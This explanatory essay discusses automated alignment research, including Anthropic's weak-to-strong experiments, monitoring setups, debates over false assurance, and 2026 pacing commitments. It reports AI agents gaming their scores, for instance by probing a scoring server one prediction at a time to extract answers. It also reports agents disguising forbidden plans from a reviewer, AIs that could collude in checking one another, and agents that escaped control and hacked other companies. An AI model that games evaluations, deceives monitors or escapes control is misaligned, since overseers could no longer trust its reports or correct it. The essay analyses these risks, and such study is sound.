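Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) shows how far automated research can go when researchers do have a good test. In the experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the stronger model stands in for an AI smarter than humans.

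The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A small model labelled the examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model learned from those labels. The researchers then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on the correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

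Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23. The nine AI agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and shared its results with the others. Agents that started without different suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the humans. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective.

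The researchers next tried the two best methods on tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that it used a method that had recovered 0.78 on the original task, and that the gain was only half a point. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

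The agents also cheated, which researchers call reward hacking. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but none had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

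Anthropic caught these entries and disqualified them. But Wen and colleagues report that a common safeguard, testing on questions of a different kind from the training questions, didn't catch methods that exploited quirks in the mathematics and coding data. They recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Since the agents could submit as many answers as they liked on the original task, the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97.

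Supporters of the plan can point out that the AIs did far better than people on a problem that matters for supervising smarter AI. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, which supports Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the researchers could calculate the score only because they already had the correct labels, and that nobody will have such labels for a superintelligence. Anthropic itself says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are not as neat. The experiment is strong evidence that AIs can search for methods when people have a good test, but it gives little reason to think that people can do without such a test.

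Anthropic's later study of alignment post-training, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used stricter controls. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. They also kept one set of tests hidden from the agents. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the cheating agents had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. But in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and one wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". The researchers did not report any of the 39 as the best method for its problem.

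In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for plans in which each AI aligns its successor, although Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

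### When the AI means to mislead

The agents that tried to fool a reviewer did so to get a better score, and Chen and colleagues say they weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming AI would be harder to catch. Carlsmith explains that people could no longer trust what they learned by studying its behaviour. They would have to rely on judging its research, some of which it might have designed to mislead them.

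Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do alignment research may not scheme, particularly if they resemble current models. If they do scheme, developers might be able to detect it and train it away. As a temporary last resort, developers could use AIs they suspect of scheming, but only for work that humans can check very thoroughly, such as experiments and formal proofs. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development.

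Developers could also have AIs check one another. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this stops working once the AIs are smart enough to reason about each other's code. He imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with staples submitting a dangerous design to a checker that wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design, and a checker that could verify this commitment would have a reason to approve it.

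Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences could not make this kind of bargain, so his objection doesn't rule out using the first automated researchers to check each other. They might still collude in simpler ways or overlook the same mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers and monitors were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the 39 cases include only cheating that one copy could recognise in another.

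## Whether the plan gives false assurance and speeds up deployment

Tests that miss errors do little harm until someone relies on them. Suppose an AI devises an alignment method that passes every test on a company's current models. The company concludes that the problem is under control, so it trains a much stronger model or releases one it had been holding back. If the method then fails, the company would have been safer without it, because it might have waited.

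Yudkowsky and Soares themselves supply the first and last steps of this story. They think success with weak systems is poor evidence about powerful ones, and in the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2023, the developers make a system more powerful after an AI's predictions about it come true. The middle step, that having the plan makes a company more willing to proceed, comes mostly from other people, though Soares came close to saying it in his comments to Altman.

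### How much a passed test should reassure anyone

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike answered that the team would measure progress on parts of its research plan, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and monitor how quickly the technology was developing. He didn't think GPT-5 would need the kind of alignment a superintelligence needs, but because it would be more capable than GPT-4, he thought its alignment would indicate whether the team was making progress. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

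Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to measure progress this way, because success with GPT-5 might mean little for a superintelligence. Failure might mislead the team too, since some methods may work only on more capable models.

Someone on the team, evidently Leike, replied under the post. He agreed that a better-aligned GPT-5 would not show that the team was solving alignment for superintelligence. But he said the team's immediate aim was to align a human-level researcher, and methods for doing that would have to start working on some earlier model, for which GPT-5 was a good candidate. OpenAI disbanded the team before GPT-5 came out, so the team never had to judge the result.

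The disagreement comes down to how often bad methods pass the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gives a new method a 20% chance of working on a much stronger model, and that methods which would work there pass today's tests 95% of the time. If methods that would fail later pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the company's confidence to

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.70.

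If they pass 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.23, so the company has learned almost nothing. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second case, because he expects many problems to appear late. Leike's reply is more plausible for an AI only slightly more capable than the ones people have tested.

Automation makes false passes more likely because AIs can try so many methods. If each bad method has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The reply to Mowshowitz discussed a similar problem with tests of a model's internal workings. If developers train a new model every day and keep whichever settings satisfy the testers, they gradually select for models that pass. If they instead submit one model a week for a yes-or-no verdict, they learn at most one bit a week about how to pass. A company would find it hard to keep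 to that limit with agents like Anthropic's, which produced more than a thousand methods in one study.

### Deploying weak systems first

In a draft post from early 2023, Altman argued that OpenAI should keep deploying less powerful systems and learning from them, to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Soares commented that this would not help with the kind of one-shot problem he expected, and that it struck him as a "rationalization" for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. In the published version, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize".

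Soares was describing a motive, which is hard to prove from outside. Deployment does teach a company things it could not learn in a laboratory, and a company can sincerely believe this while also earning revenue from deployment. His stronger point is that a company cannot observe the failure he fears most in systems too weak to kill everyone.

In item 26 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that better tests would not be enough either, because learning that a moderately powerful AI is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build a more powerful AI that isn't. If one company refuses to run the dangerous system, another can build its own. A true alarm is still valuable because it gives a company a reason to stop and evidence to show its rivals and its government, but its value depends on whether they act on it.

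### Alignment researchers that can also make AI more capable

Mowshowitz also objected that a human-level alignment researcher is a human-level capabilities researcher, able to make AI more powerful. Alignment research takes general skills and knowledge, so a company that builds an AI to do it has also built one that can help develop its successors. He worried that the plan would leave less time for alignment research.

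Leike had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that companies would automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever his team did. He also pointed out that AI had improved mainly because companies used more computing power. The amount they used had doubled about every 3.4 months, while research had doubled efficiency only about every 16 months. At those rates, computing power grows about 26-fold in the time efficiency takes to double, so faster research would add comparatively little. Leike gave this second argument little weight because the trend might not last.

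Mowshowitz thought the first argument was a reason for pessimism. If everyone will use automated researchers to make AI more capable as soon as such researchers exist, nobody can reserve them for alignment. He did not expect self-interest to correct this, because the first company to succeed gets the benefits but bears only a small part of the harm if its AI kills everyone.

By 2026 Leike's prediction looked right. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Giving up on automated alignment research would therefore not have prevented automated capabilities research. This weakens the charge that the plan causes the acceleration, but companies still have to decide how much of their AI labour to devote to safety.

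Mowshowitz feared a failure that looked like success more than an obvious one. He wrote that he would happily take a 0.1% chance of solving the problem if, the other 99.9% of the time, everyone knew the project had failed and learned from it.

### Improving safeguards model by model

Leike thinks companies can keep improving their safeguards because each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers wrote a minimal compiler by hand and used it to build a better one, and nobody calls that circular. The comparison works well for honest mistakes, which programmers can find and fix in the next version, but less well for deliberate sabotage, because a compromised compiler can pass a hidden back door to every compiler that people build with it.

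Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, goes further than Leike. Transformer quotes him as writing that developers can fail at alignment many times "and still be OK". He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. He quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

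They may be right. But their change of mind shows that good behaviour in current models can persuade well-informed people that much of the problem is solved. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument leaves that step to others. Leike is more careful. He told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

Iteration also requires companies to notice failures and admit them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July, and in August people learned that the events were much worse than it had implied. Everyone survived, as Garriga-Alonso would expect, and researchers can now study what went wrong. But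 the delay is a bad sign for any plan that depends on prompt and honest reporting.

### Stopping at human level

A company could reduce the danger by halting capabilities work once its AIs are good enough to do alignment research, and working on safety instead. Carlsmith calls this stage a "sweet spot", where the AIs can greatly improve safety but, with precautions in place, cannot take over. If companies can pause for only a limited time, he thinks this may be the best point to do so, because they can use AI labour during the pause.

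Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because safety will fall behind if AIs speed up capabilities research while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. But he lists practical obstacles that could defeat the effort even if the AIs are honest. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Adapting an AI to a particular kind of research also takes a lot of unglamorous engineering. And a company may not provide enough computing power, staff or time. Carlsmith's only answer is that people must put in the work and make the time. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power suggests that a company can easily fail to provide the resources needed.

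He also doubts that companies racing ahead would stop when they should, even if they promise to do so at the last moment, partly because racing builds momentum. He worries too that the idea of using AI for safety could give companies cover to develop dangerous AI, and could make people complacent about the work that humans still have to do.

A binding promise to stop might help. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked OpenAI to commit to abandoning capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. Mowshowitz wanted such a commitment but thought it could backfire, because a company that must stop unless it succeeds has a strong incentive to believe it has succeeded.

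Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more flexible version. One company would stop capabilities research on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The company would lose less than if it gave up for good, and it would not need to wait for a treaty. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* saw the main obstacle as intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

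### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic's recent conduct is the best available test of whether a company that relies on automated alignment research will also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation and announced some voluntary steps.

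Amodei wants to prevent AIs from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and says its inadequacy nearly left him speechless.

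Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security and that no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

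These decisions count against the simplest version of the false-assurance argument. Anthropic had published encouraging results from its automated researchers, but it still judged its alignment work not good enough to begin the next training run. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to tell whether it had.

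The delay probably gains very little time, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. The waiting periods would do more if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

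| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. The gains are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

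Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim about the risks. The promise to stop depends on Anthropic recognising that its methods are failing, so Yudkowsky's question to Leike applies to Anthropic too.

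### The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, so that no company has to rely on its own judgement or fear that a rival will overtake it. *The Problem* says an aggressive enough policy response can still avert catastrophe. They held to this position in 2026. That September, Soares argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that people must act on the warning signs immediately.

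A halt would give alignment researchers time to catch up. Soares told Altman in 2023 that if capabilities research stopped at that point, there would be many years of alignment work to do, including making AI systems easier to understand. But he and Yudkowsky do not expect today's researchers to solve alignment. Carlsmith quotes an early 2024 account of their view that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers, and let those people solve it.

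Some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares have moved closer to their position. Christiano, who argued against *AGI Ruin* in 2022, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland's group also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that.

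Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would deprive people of great benefits, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously than Amodei does but also doubts that the world could sustain a long global pause. He would therefore need strong evidence before giving up on AI labour and relying on a pause alone.
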